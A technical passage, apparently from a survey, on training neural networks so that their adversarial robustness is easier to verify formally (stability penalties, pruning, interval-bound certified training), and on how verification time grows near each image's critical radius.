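|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 77.6% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 178.4 s |
| Adversarial | 200 | 69.6% | 54.3% | 39.5% | 50.8% | 63.8 s |
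| ReLU-stability penalty | 200 | 69.3% | 56.7% | 44.5% | 60.9% | 44.4 s |
| Same, tuned for accuracy | 200 | 75.0% | 26.4% | 1.5% | 8.5% | 171.9 s |
| Consistency penalty | 200 | 69.0% | 56.4% | 46.0% | 77.6% | 37.8 s |
| Same, tuned for accuracy | 200 | 75.0% | 56.1% | 33.0% | 46.3% | 87.0 s |
| Consistency penalty | 50 | 62.5% | 51.6% | 54% | 79.6% | 5.0 s |
| Certified (SABR) | 50 | 59.6% | 48.5% | 50% | 87.6% | 3.5 s |

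Verification took an average of 49.6 seconds for the ordinary network and 41.7 for the adversarially trained one over all 200 queries, but these similar averages don't mean the two networks are equally hard to verify. The two averages for the ordinary network imply that at least 72% of its queries were violated. The verifier ran out of time on nearly all the others.

The last two rows don't show whether certified training is better or worse than a consistency penalty. With 50 queries, the difference between 54% and 50% is two images. In the same test on MNIST at radius 0.1, the SABR network reached only 89.3% accuracy and the verifier proved 22% of its queries, compared with 97.6% accuracy and 100% of queries for the network trained with a consistency penalty. Xiao and colleagues list a certified network from 2018 with 99.0% accuracy and 96.6% proved at that radius, so the SABR network was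 probably badly tuned.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives a clearer comparison of adversarial and certified training by verifying both kinds of network on the same 500 CIFAR-10 images. Both networks used a seven-layer convolutional architecture, and the verifier had up to 600 seconds per image. At radius 2/255, the adversarially trained network had 88.2% accuracy, or 73.3% under attack, but the verifier proved it robust on only 1.2% of the images. The network with certified training had 81.6% accuracy, or 70.7% under attack, and was proved robust on 64.4%. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had 78.2% accuracy and was proved robust on 0.0% of the images, while the network with certified training had 55.1% accuracy and was proved robust on 35.8%.

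The adversarially trained network may well be robust on more images than the certified one. For about 72% of the images, the attack found no adversarial example and the verifier could not prove robustness, so it is unknown whether the network is robust on them.

### A penalty on unstable neurons

The ReLU-stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues dates from 2018. During training, interval arithmetic gives each ReLU a lower bound l and an upper bound u, and the training loss grows by a small multiple of

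−tanh(1 + l·u)

for each ReLU. The product l·u is negative exactly when the bounds lie on both sides of zero. A penalty that simply counted those neurons would be flat almost everywhere, and training needs a slope to follow. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth step from −1 to 1, so the penalty is close to 1 for a widely unstable neuron and close to −1 for a clearly stable one.

Training can lower this penalty by making a neuron stable or by narrowing its range while it stays unstable. In the small example network at radius 0.15, z2 ranges from −0.3 to 0.3 and has a penalty of −0.72. Lowering its bias by 0.3 makes it inactive throughout the box, and the penalty falls to −0.76. Halving its weights instead leaves it unstable, between −0.15 and 0.15, yet the penalty falls almost as far, to −0.75. The product l·u in the penalty also appears in the largest error of the triangle relaxation,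 −l·u/(u − l). The penalty therefore tightens relaxations as well as removing unstable neurons, and the speed-up it brings doesn't show which effect matters more.

Xiao and colleagues added the penalty after several simpler steps. The table shows MNIST networks at radius 0.1, verified with the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues. Each row includes the steps from the rows above it.

| Step added | Accuracy | Possibly unstable | Proved robust | Solving time | Bounding and set-up |
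|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19.00% | 2,970 s | 651 s |
| L1 penalty on weights | 99.00% | 505 | 82.17% | 22.0 s | 79.1 s |
| Zeroing tiny weights | 98.99% | 503 | 89.13% | 11.7 s | 19.3 s |
| Pruning rarely used ReLUs | 98.94% | 278 | 91.58% | 6.4 s | 9.6 s |
| ReLU-stability penalty | 98.68% | 101 | 94.33% | 0.5 s | 5.0 s |

(The first row covers 100 images with a limit of an hour each, the others all 10,000 test images with a limit of 120 seconds.)

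The stability penalty made solving 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. Total time, including bounding and set-up, fell by about a factor of three, from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the penalty made the network easier to verify but had much larger drawbacks. It cut the number of possibly unstable ReLUs from 666 to 54 and the solving time from 82.9 to 22.3 seconds, and the share of images proved robust rose from 7.1% to 20.3%. But accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%. The network quite possibly also became less robust, because the verifier found more counterexamples and the share of images on which it could possibly be robust fell from 33.5% to 22.7%.

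### Sparse weights and pruned neurons

Most of the improvement on MNIST came before the stability penalty was added. An L1 penalty cut the number of possibly unstable ReLUs by two thirds. It adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss, which drives many weights to zero or close to it. The reduction is plausible because smaller weights give narrower pre-activation ranges, which are less likely to contain zero.

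Sparsity also saves time without making more ReLUs stable. Setting every weight below 0.001 to zero barely changed the number of possibly unstable ReLUs, from 505 to 503, but nearly halved the solving time and cut the bounding and set-up time by three quarters. Zero weights remove terms from the linear programs, so the solver does less work at each node. Tjeng and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they zeroed most weights of their 500-ReLU network. Xiao and colleagues also found that some queries took long even with few unstable neurons, and did not determine what else makes them hard.

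Pruning a ReLU means replacing it with a linear function. If a ReLU was active on fewer than 10% of the training images, Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a constant zero, and if it was inactive on fewer than 10%, they let its input pass through unchanged. This removed 45% of the possibly unstable ReLUs and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points. Many of the neurons that the verifier might have had to branch on therefore contributed almost nothing to the classification.

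### Eighteen ways to stabilise a network

When one penalty is tested with one verifier, its success could be specific to that pairing. In *Training for Verification* (2024), Xu, Mozumder and colleagues combined three stabilising methods with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable, and tested the resulting 18 variants with α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum.

The methods besides the ReLU-stability penalty are bias shaping and stable pruning. Bias shaping changes only the biases of neurons that are almost stable. In the small example at radius 0.3, z1 ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so raising its bias by 0.1 makes it always active. The range of z3 is −1.5 to 0.3, so lowering its bias by 0.3 makes it always inactive. Stable pruning deletes unstable neurons whose upper bound is close to zero. Training continues after each change so that the other weights can compensate.

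The networks were two MNIST classifiers, with two and six layers of 256 ReLUs, and a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier. Xu and colleagues had found that verifiers solved 89% of the 2022 competition's instances within 30 seconds, mostly with a quick attack or a single round of bounding. To get harder queries, they chose radii at which about as many queries were robust as violated. These radii were small because the baseline networks had ordinary training. They were between 0.012 and 0.02 on MNIST and below 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Each network had 50 queries with a limit of 300 seconds, and every training run was repeated with five random seeds.

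| Network | Best gain in stable neurons without loss of accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | more than 26 percentage points | ReLU-stability penalty |
| MNIST, six layers | 55 percentage points | ReLU-stability penalty |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | about 1 percentage point | stable pruning |

Across the study, the ReLU-stability penalty let a verifier solve up to 5.92 times as many queries without a loss of accuracy. The largest speed-up at unchanged accuracy was 14-fold, for MN-BaB on the two-layer network, where it had already solved all 50 queries before stabilisation. That speed-up rose to more than 30-fold with a loss of about one point of accuracy. Bias shaping let α,β-CROWN solve 1.67 times as many queries on the two-layer network, also with a loss of about one point of accuracy. The convolutional network gained little because most of its neurons were already stable.

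These are the best results among many combinations, and no variant was best in every case. More precise estimates of instability did not reliably help. The most precise estimate made training with the ReLU-stability penalty take more than five times as long, while interval bounds, or just the phases observed on training images, were often as good or better. The number of solved queries also includes counterexamples, so it could rise because a network became less robust.

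### Keeping neurons consistent without bounds

The ReLU-stability penalty relies on bounds that get looser with every layer and with a larger radius. If a neuron's bounds are l = −3 and u = 3, the penalty is almost exactly 1 and nearly flat, so its gradient does little to make the neuron stable. This may be one reason the penalty works poorly on larger networks.

Neuron behaviour consistency does not use bounds. For each training image, an attack searches for a nearby image that changes the network's pre-activations as much as possible. The training loss is lower when the pre-activations on the two images are more similar. It measures similarity in each layer by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of pre-activations, because the number of neurons with the same phase on both images has no useful gradient. The loss gives small layers more weight than large ones and separately penalises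 differences in the output.

Using an attack to identify unstable neurons can miss some of them, because the attack finds only one nearby image. Interval bounds instead flag too many neurons as unstable. The attack-based method can't prove anything during training, but a verifier is run afterwards to do that.

The advantage was largest on a big MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, the same number as in Tjeng and colleagues' large convolutional network. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* reports these results at radius 0.2 with a 120-second limit. The times again exclude violated queries.

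| Training | Accuracy | Stable neurons | Proved robust | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.3% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 119.8 s |
| ReLU-stability penalty | 99.3% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 118.3 s |
| Consistency penalty | 99.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% | 71.9 s |
| Adversarial and consistency | 98.9% | 80.6% | 83.4% | 25.4 s |
| ReLU-stability and consistency | 98.8% | 78.9% | 88.5% | 15.8 s |

A network trained with only a consistency penalty still had about 15,000 unstable neurons on average, yet the verifier proved nearly half the queries within two minutes. Its bounds must have covered huge numbers of activation patterns at once. At radius 0.3, 52.5% of the same network's neurons were stable, and the verifier proved none of the queries.

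Combining methods had little effect on accuracy on MNIST but sometimes reduced it more on other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, adding the consistency penalty to adversarial training lowered the large network's accuracy by 13 points and raised the proved share at radius 0.1 from 0.2% to 48.7%.

### How an interval loss changes a network

Certified training puts the bound itself into the training loss, usually the one from interval bound propagation. For an affine layer with weights W and bias b, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes the interval rule in terms of the centre c and half-width r of each interval:

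new centre = W·c + b, new half-width = |W|·r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. At the output the intervals give a lower bound on every margin, and the loss treats those lower bounds as if they were the real margins. The loss becomes small only if intervals alone almost prove that the training image is robust.

In a network with one hidden layer, the effect of such a loss on a hidden neuron depends on the sign of the neuron's weight v in the margin. Let the neuron's bounds be l = c − r and u = c + r. If v is positive, the neuron supports the correct class and adds v·max(0, l) to the margin's lower bound. This term is positive only if the neuron is active throughout the box, and training then pushes l further above zero. If l is negative, the term is zero, however large u is. If v is negative, the neuron counts against the correct class and subtracts |v|·max(0, u) from the lower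 bound, so training pushes u down until the neuron is inactive throughout the box.

The half-width r makes the bound worse in both cases. In the first layer, r equals epsilon times the sum of the absolute incoming weights, so lowering the loss also shrinks those weights, much as an L1 penalty would. Xiao and colleagues point out that adversarial training has the same effect on a purely linear network, because a perturbation can change the output by at most epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights.

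A network can become easy to verify through smaller weights, stable neurons, or both. For the small network at radius 0.15, the interval bound on the margin is −0.1. Halving the weights of z2 raises the bound to 0.05, which is enough for a proof even though z2 is still unstable. Lowering the bias of z2 by 0.3 makes that neuron inactive and raises the bound to 0.2.

The second change also shows how accuracy may be lost. Inside the box, the network no longer responds to the difference between x1 and x2. If that difference helped distinguish two classes, the network has lost useful information there. The neuron can still be active around other inputs, so it is not necessarily dead.

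Interval losses also penalize harmless functions. Xiao and colleagues give an example with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, x + 2 and 2 − x. Their sum is always 4, but interval arithmetic bounds it between 3 and 5. An interval loss penalizes this width and shrinks the weights, even though the x terms cancel. In a deep network, each layer multiplies the half-widths by |W|, so training discourages any function that relies on such cancellation.

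The shares of stable neurons given above fit this account, as does the MNIST experiment, in which a certified network had far fewer possibly unstable neurons than an adversarially trained one. But the published shares count active and inactive neurons together, so they don't show how much of the stability comes from neurons that have become inactive near the training images.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

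In experiments, tighter relaxations have often produced worse networks, although one would expect better ones because interval bounds penalize harmless functions. De Palma cites earlier studies in which the loosest relaxations did best in training, and attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity.

Training follows the slope of the loss, and even a tight bound can have a misleading slope. For an unstable neuron, some fast relaxations keep only one of the triangle's two lower edges, y ≥ z if u is larger than −l and y ≥ 0 otherwise. When u crosses −l, the lower edge tilts abruptly and the bound on the margin can jump. Interval bounds don't jump this way, because max(0, l) and max(0, u) change gradually.

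The best bound to use in training seems to depend on the perturbation radius. CROWN-IBP bounds the output with a tighter linear relaxation and, in its original form, gradually switches to interval bounds during training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used an automatic search to choose how far to switch. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best networks kept more of the tighter bound until the end of training, while at 8/255, strong certified accuracy required dropping it almost completely.

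Tight relaxations may still have unused potential. De Palma cites recent work that found that networks trained with them can represent more functions, and other work that tries to reduce the difficulties in training.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

An exact verifier can branch, so a network doesn't have to be provable with interval bounds alone. The leading certified training methods therefore use a loss between the one found by an attack, which underestimates the worst-case loss, and the one computed from interval bounds, which overestimates it.

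On the small network at radius 0.15, the smallest margin an attack can find is 0.2, and the interval bound on the margin is −0.1. CC-IBP computes the loss at a weighted average of the two, which is 0.05 with equal weights. MTL-IBP averages the two losses instead of the two margins. SABR uses the attack to place a smaller box inside the region and bounds the network only on that box. If the attack returns (0.35, 0.35) and the smaller box has half the width of the region, the box covers 0.35 to 0.5 in each input. On this box, z1 is at least 0.2 and z2 is at most 0.15, so SABR also trains on a margin of 0.05.

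None of these values proves anything about the full region. Training with them pushes the network less strongly toward small weights and inactive neurons, and leaves some unstable neurons for the verifier to handle. Each method has a setting that moves it gradually from pure adversarial training to a pure interval loss, and De Palma reports that this flexibility was crucial for good results.

De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, first trains a teacher network adversarially. It then trains a second network of the same architecture with CC-IBP, while also training it to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer. The table gives averages over six runs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image. Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet64 are collections of small photographs with many more classes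 than CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.8% | 69.0% | 63.5% | none used |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.1% | 36.1% | 34.9% | none used |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% | 78.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.3% | 30.0% | 26.5% | none used |
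| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.4% | 16.8% | 13.6% | none used |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% | 40.3% |

De Palma describes the CC-Dist results as the state of the art for certified training of ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10, the certified network is about 7 points less accurate than its adversarially trained teacher at 2/255, but 23 points less accurate at 8/255.

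Some of the apparent accuracy loss from certified training was due to poor tuning. Most papers report one hand-chosen setting per method, which makes it hard to tell a better method from a better-tuned one. Kaulen and colleagues instead did 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark and kept every network that no other beat in both accuracy and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR improved on earlier published results by more than one percentage point in both measures. The older CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of accuracy, and on Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP improved by about two points in both measures.

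At 8/255, however, they found only marginal progress since interval training began. Xiao and colleagues quote figures that support this. A certified network from 2018 already had 54.2% accuracy and 35.2% certified accuracy, although at a slightly smaller radius (7.65/255) and on only 500 images. De Palma notes that networks designed to limit how fast their output can change do better at 8/255, and suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at that radius.

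Published accuracies are also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they report results on. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were worse in every case.

Even these networks have queries that take very long. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, verification at 2/255 took 1,311 hours in total for the MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours for the SABR networks. A limit of 100 seconds cut these totals by more than four fifths, to 208 and 227 hours, and gave the same set of best networks. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers train networks that are quick to verify instead of raising time limits to verify a few more images.

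### Are these networks only simpler functions?

Training may make verification easy only by making the network do less. A network that always gave the same answer would have no unstable neurons and be trivial to verify. Xiao and colleagues wrote that many of their methods seem to compress networks into simpler forms.

Heavy penalties do have this effect. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* varies the weight on the consistency penalty for the small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, using 50 queries:

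| Weight on penalty | Accuracy | Under attack | Stable neurons | Proved robust | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 180.0 s |
| 1 | 72.2% | 49.1% | 42.1% | 22% | 96.1 s |
| 3 | 70.0% | 53.2% | 60.9% | 34% | 71.0 s |
| 6 | 67.1% | 52.5% | 71.8% | 32% | 42.9 s |
| 9 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 74.3% | 32% | 34.4 s |

Raising the penalty's weight up to 3 increases the number of images the verifier can prove robust. Raising it further lowers accuracy by another four points and halves verification time, but the verifier proves no more images robust. The network trained with the largest weight would still rank first in a comparison based only on stable neurons and running time.

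Training for too large a radius can do the same. Among networks trained for 8/255 and verified at 2/255, the one trained with a consistency penalty had 91.6% stable neurons, and verification took 7.7 seconds on average, compared with 76.2% and 18.0 seconds for the adversarially trained one. But the network trained with the penalty was less accurate (51.8% against 62.8%), and the verifier proved fewer of its queries (42% against 49%).

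But lost accuracy can't explain all of the gain. In the comparison of four kinds of network, the adversarially trained network and the one with the stronger consistency penalty had nearly the same accuracy, 69.6% and 69.0%, and similar accuracy under attack, but their mean verification times differed by a factor of 1.7. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the consistency penalty gave 77.0% accuracy and 66.7% under attack, while adversarial training gave 77.8% and 60.1%. The verifier proved 25.6% of the queries with the consistency penalty and 1.0% with adversarial training. The mean times were 126.2 and 177.2 seconds, respectively.

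Xiao and colleagues argue that most networks have more parameters than they need, so a penalty can remove complexity that the verifier has to handle but the classifier hardly uses. Their MNIST results are good evidence for this, since pruning nearly half of the possibly unstable ReLUs left accuracy almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues explain the success of stable pruning on their convolutional network in the same way.

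Equal accuracy does not prove that two functions are equally complex, so part of the objection still stands. It is strongest for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the ReLU-stability penalty lowered accuracy by ten points and certified networks still lose far more accuracy than at 2/255. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons than an MNIST one. If so, training can remove only so many of these neurons before the network can no longer do its task.

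## Verification time near the critical radius

Most comparisons so far kept the radius fixed and changed the network or its training, but researchers can also keep the network and image fixed and increase the radius. As the radius grows, the answer changes only once, from robust to violated, because each box contains all smaller boxes around the same image, so a counterexample in one box is also in every larger box. The answer changes at the image's critical radius, and queries close to this radius are often the hardest to settle.

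### The small network at growing radii

In the three-neuron network, z2 is the only unstable neuron at radii up to 0.2, and the smallest margin in the box is 0.5 − 2·epsilon. Intervals prove a margin of at least 0.5 − 4·epsilon, which is positive at radii below 0.125. The triangle relaxation proves at least 0.5 − 3·epsilon, which is positive below 1/6. Above 0.2, z3 is also unstable, and the worst input is the corner (0.5 + epsilon, 0.5 − epsilon), where the margin is 1.1 − 5·epsilon and reaches zero at the critical radius, 0.22. At 0.23, the corner is (0.73, 0.27) and its margin is −0.05.

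| Radius | Smallest margin | Interval bound | Triangle bound | Pieces needed with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 4 |
| 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.37 | −0.15 | 9 |
| 0.219 | 0.005 | −0.433 | −0.195 | 12 |
| 0.2199 | 0.0005 | −0.4393 | −0.1995 | 15 |
| 0.23 | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.25 | violated |

At radii between 1/6 and 0.22, even the triangle relaxation needs splitting. One split on z2 is enough throughout this range if the verifier uses the constraint that the split adds. The last column is for a verifier that only halves the range of x1 repeatedly and bounds each piece with intervals. In the piece that contains the worst corner, the interval bound is too low by exactly the width of the piece, so the piece has to be narrower than the margin. Each time the distance to the critical radius shrinks tenfold,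 the verifier needs about three more pieces, so the number of pieces grows without limit as the radius approaches the critical value.

The reason is general. A verifier can close a subproblem only if the error of its bound is smaller than the true minimum there. One of the subproblems contains the worst input of the whole box. There, the error must be smaller than the smallest margin in the box, which is close to zero near the critical radius. Suppose that changing every input coordinate by at most d changes the margin by at most L·d. Then

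smallest margin at radius epsilon ≤ L·(critical radius − epsilon),

because the margin reaches zero at some input in the box of critical radius, and the smaller box contains an input that differs from it by at most the difference between the two radii. In the example, L is 5 near the corner and the two sides are equal.

No relaxation escapes this requirement, but with neuron splitting there are at most 2^U cases even at the critical radius.

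### Measuring critical radii

A verifier usually checks only whether a network is robust at one given radius, so finding the critical radius takes a series of queries. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020), this was slow even for a tiny MNIST classifier with about 100 neurons, because each query took 11 seconds on average.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) searched for the critical radius in a list of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. They ran two queries at a time, at one third and two thirds of the remaining range. An ordinary binary search tests only the middle and has to wait if that query is slow. With two queries, a proof at the larger radius also settles the smaller one, and a counterexample at the smaller radius also settles the larger one.

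They first applied this to 12 fully connected MNIST classifiers, trained in the ordinary way, with about 100 to 3,000 neurons each. The verifier was a branch-and-bound program that ran without a graphics processor, and each query had a one-hour limit. Training images needed about 12 queries each, and a query took 17 minutes of processor time on average. Of 2,301 network-image pairs, only 61 had an unresolved query between the largest radius proved robust and the smallest radius with a known counterexample. For the others, the search located the critical radius to within 0.002.

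Critical radii varied widely between images. On one nine-layer network, the radii for training images had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. This is modest support, since there were only about 100 images per network. The test did reject the log-normal fit in a check with 400 images, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded values.

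This spread affects any experiment that uses a single radius. One of the networks was robust on all the training images at radius 0.012 but on only 49% of them at 0.04, so many more queries are likely to be close to the boundary at 0.04. An image's critical radius also depends on the network, so at the same radius an image can give a query near the boundary on one network and far from it on another. Between pairs of networks, the rank correlation of critical radii averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images.

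### Robust networks with wide unresolved intervals

The searches became much harder when Bosman and colleagues changed how the networks were trained. The table covers three architectures. One is a fully connected MNIST network with 512 neurons, tested with the same verifier as before. The others are a fully connected network for German traffic signs with about 6,000 neurons and a convolutional MNIST network with about 5,000, both tested with α,β-CROWN on GPUs. FGSM and PGD are attacks used in adversarial training. DiffAI is a form of certified training because it trains on bounds computed over a region. The unresolved interval runs from the largest radius proved robust to the smallest radius with a known counterexample. It cannot be shorter than the step between tested radii, which was 0.002 on MNIST and 0.004 on traffic signs.

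| Network | Training | Mean radius proved | Images with unresolved queries | Mean unresolved interval | Mean time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 512 neurons | ordinary | 0.031 | 5% | 0.002 | 5 min |
| | FGSM | 0.174 | 31% | 0.003 | 23 min |
| | PGD | 0.268 | 35% | 0.003 | 20 min |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 0.007 | 63% | 0.010 | 12 min |
| | FGSM | 0.014 | 76% | 0.028 | 33 min |
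| | PGD | 0.015 | 85% | 0.029 | 35 min |
| MNIST, convolutional | ordinary | 0.138 | 76% | 0.012 | 13 min |
| | DiffAI | 0.149 | 73% | 0.006 | 5 min |
| | PGD | 0.159 | 98% | 0.037 | 25 min |

On the traffic-sign network trained with PGD, the smallest known counterexample has an average radius of about 0.044, roughly three times the average largest radius proved robust. The critical radius lies somewhere between the two, but these data are not enough to locate it. The hard region can therefore be wide, starting well below the critical radius, where the network is still comfortably robust.

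Bosman and colleagues attribute most of these unresolved intervals to the complexity of queries near the transition. This explanation is plausible for the traffic-sign network in the table, whose unresolved queries were all timeouts. It does not explain the results for two convolutional traffic-sign networks, where no query timed out but hundreds or thousands ended in errors. The graphics cards had only 11 gigabytes of memory, so those errors may show little about how hard the queries were.

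Adversarially trained networks took less time to verify than ordinary ones in the earlier comparison of training methods at a fixed radius. They take more time here because the search is for each network's own critical radius. Adversarial training increases that radius, so the queries that determine it cover larger boxes.

### Why violated queries are usually quick

Above the critical radius, a single input that violates the property settles the query, and an attack can often find one without any branching. *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) shows this pattern for a network that reads an image and outputs a sequence. The query asked whether any change to the image within the radius could make the sequence longer than the correct one. At small radii the solver proved for many images that none could, and at large radii an attack found changes that did. At the radii in between, a large share of images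 remained undecided after 30 minutes.

Testing a solver that runs no attack shows how much of the speed on violated queries comes from attacks. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) used SYMPHONY, an open-source mixed-integer programming solver that they don't claim is competitive with current verifiers. They tested radii from 0.001 to 0.4 on three fully connected MNIST networks and ten images. They started with 20 radii spaced 0.02 apart, then moved towards the boundary from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query reached the one-hour limit.

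| Network | Robust | Violated | Timeouts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 104 | 10 | 144 | 2 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | 118 | 26 | 138 | 1 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 63 | 0 | 192 | 0 |

Timeouts were especially common where answers change from robust to violated, but they also occurred at larger radii. In the 2025 study, the mean critical radii of these three networks on test images were between 0.034 and 0.067, so for a typical image at least 16 of the first 20 radii should yield violations. The solver found only 36 violations in 798 queries. Most queries expected to be violated timed out, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to the lack of an attack. With this solver, difficulty rises with the radius and then mostly stays high.

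Attacks also fail, mostly just above the critical radius. Suppose the critical radius is 0.04 and the closest counterexample an attack can find differs from the image by up to 0.05 in each coordinate. That counterexample settles every query at radius 0.05 or more, but the violated queries between 0.04 and 0.05 remain open.

In the small network, an attack that starts at a random point of the box and takes small steps that lower the margin can miss a counterexample. At radius 0.23, a start with x1 below x2 leads to the corner (0.27, 0.27), where the margin is 0.04 and no small step lowers it. A start with x1 above x2 leads to the lower edge of the box. From there, the attack reaches the counterexample only if x1 is above 0.64, because z3 is active only in that range and moving right lowers the margin only when z3 is active. About 18% of starting points lead to a counterexample at this radius,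 compared with 13% at radius 0.221, which is closer to the critical radius.

Repeated random starts would solve this example easily, but a network with 784 inputs can have many more such dead ends. The published evidence on real networks is indirect. Missed counterexamples would explain the unresolved intervals for α,β-CROWN, which normally runs an attack before it branches, but so would robust queries that are hard to prove. Bosman and colleagues don't separate these two explanations, and they couldn't have done so without the exact critical radius.

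### The comparison with random satisfiability

Random 3-SAT problems in logic show a well-known easy-hard-easy pattern as clauses are added while the number of variables stays fixed. With few clauses per variable, nearly all formulas are satisfiable, and a solver soon finds one of many solutions. With many clauses per variable, nearly all are unsatisfiable, and a solver reaches contradictions after only a few choices. The change occurs at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and typical solvers take longest near that ratio. Researchers call it a phase transition because the drop in the share of satisfiable formulas becomes sharper as the number of variables grows.

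In verification, the radius would take the place of the clause-to-variable ratio, but a larger radius makes a solution (a counterexample) more likely, whereas a higher ratio makes one less likely. The analogy is limited because the satisfiability transition concerns the probability that a random formula has a solution. For one network and one image, nothing is random, and the answer changes at one exact radius however small the network is. Across many images, the share of robust answers falls gradually as the radius grows, because critical radii differ so much. A plot of average time against radius would therefore mix images tested far below their critical radius with others tested far above it. To look for a peak, one would have to divide each radius by the image's own critical radius.

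Random formulas and verification queries also differ on the easy side where no solution exists. For random formulas well above the threshold, proofs of unsatisfiability still grow exponentially with the number of variables, though more slowly than near the threshold. For verification, a sufficiently small box around an image normally contains no unstable neurons, so the proof needs no search. Soltanalian's robust networks also show that a proof can be hard even when there is no violation nearby.

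A full test would measure a modern verifier's running time at many multiples of known critical radii, some below 1 and some above. Neither study by Bosman and colleagues does this. The first used α,β-CROWN on some networks, but its binary search skipped most radii, and it reports averages per network. The second used a more regular set of radii, but its solver lacks attacks and modern bounding.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives part of a curve for a different kind of perturbation, in which an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. They limited their verifier to 30 minutes per query on most of the 13 networks and left out images with a known counterexample within the allowed number of pixels.

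| Pixels changed | Queries | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 56.8% |

The fall is steep, as expected when queries approach a peak in difficulty. But the number of ways to choose the pixels also grows, from 80 million for three pixels in an MNIST image to over 300 trillion for six. Leaving out images with known counterexamples removes most of the queries past the peak, which should be easier again.

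### Small margins and unstable neurons

Increasing the radius lowers the smallest margin, widens the triangles of neurons that are already unstable, and makes more neurons unstable. In the small network, the work increases before the number of unstable neurons does. Between radius 0.1 and 0.18, z2 remains the only unstable neuron, but the number of pieces needed with intervals rises from one to four.

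Changing only the property, with the network, image and radius fixed, isolates the effect of the margin. Suppose the property requires the margin to exceed c. At radius 0.15 the smallest margin is 0.2, so raising c toward 0.2 brings the property closer to a violation without changing the bounds on any neuron. The triangle relaxation proves the property for c below 0.05, and one split on z2 is enough for c up to 0.2. A verifier that repeatedly halves the range of x1 and uses interval bounds needs 2 pieces for c = 0, 32 for c = 0.19 and 512 for c = 0.199.

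So a small margin can make a query harder without adding any unstable neurons. The number of pieces grows much faster here than in the radius table, where 15 pieces were enough at a margin of 0.0005. Only one corner of that box had a margin close to the minimum. Here, the margin is 0.2 along the whole lower edge, and every piece along it has to be narrow. Difficulty can therefore depend as much on how much of the region has a margin near the minimum as on the minimum itself.

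The measurements on trained networks suggest that the larger box matters too. On the 512-neuron MNIST network, each binary search ended near the critical radius, so the late queries had small margins under all three kinds of training. But after adversarial training, queries took about four times as long and the critical radius was more than five times as large. Wider triangles and more unstable neurons could explain the longer times, but Bosman and colleagues did not count unstable neurons, and the weights also differed.

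The convolutional MNIST network allows a comparison at more similar radii. The mean proved radius was between 0.138 and 0.159 for all three versions, but a query took 5 minutes on average with DiffAI, 13 with ordinary training and 25 with PGD. A network trained on bounds can thus remain easier to verify even near its critical radius. (The critical radii themselves may differ more than the proved radii, since the PGD version had the widest unresolved intervals.)

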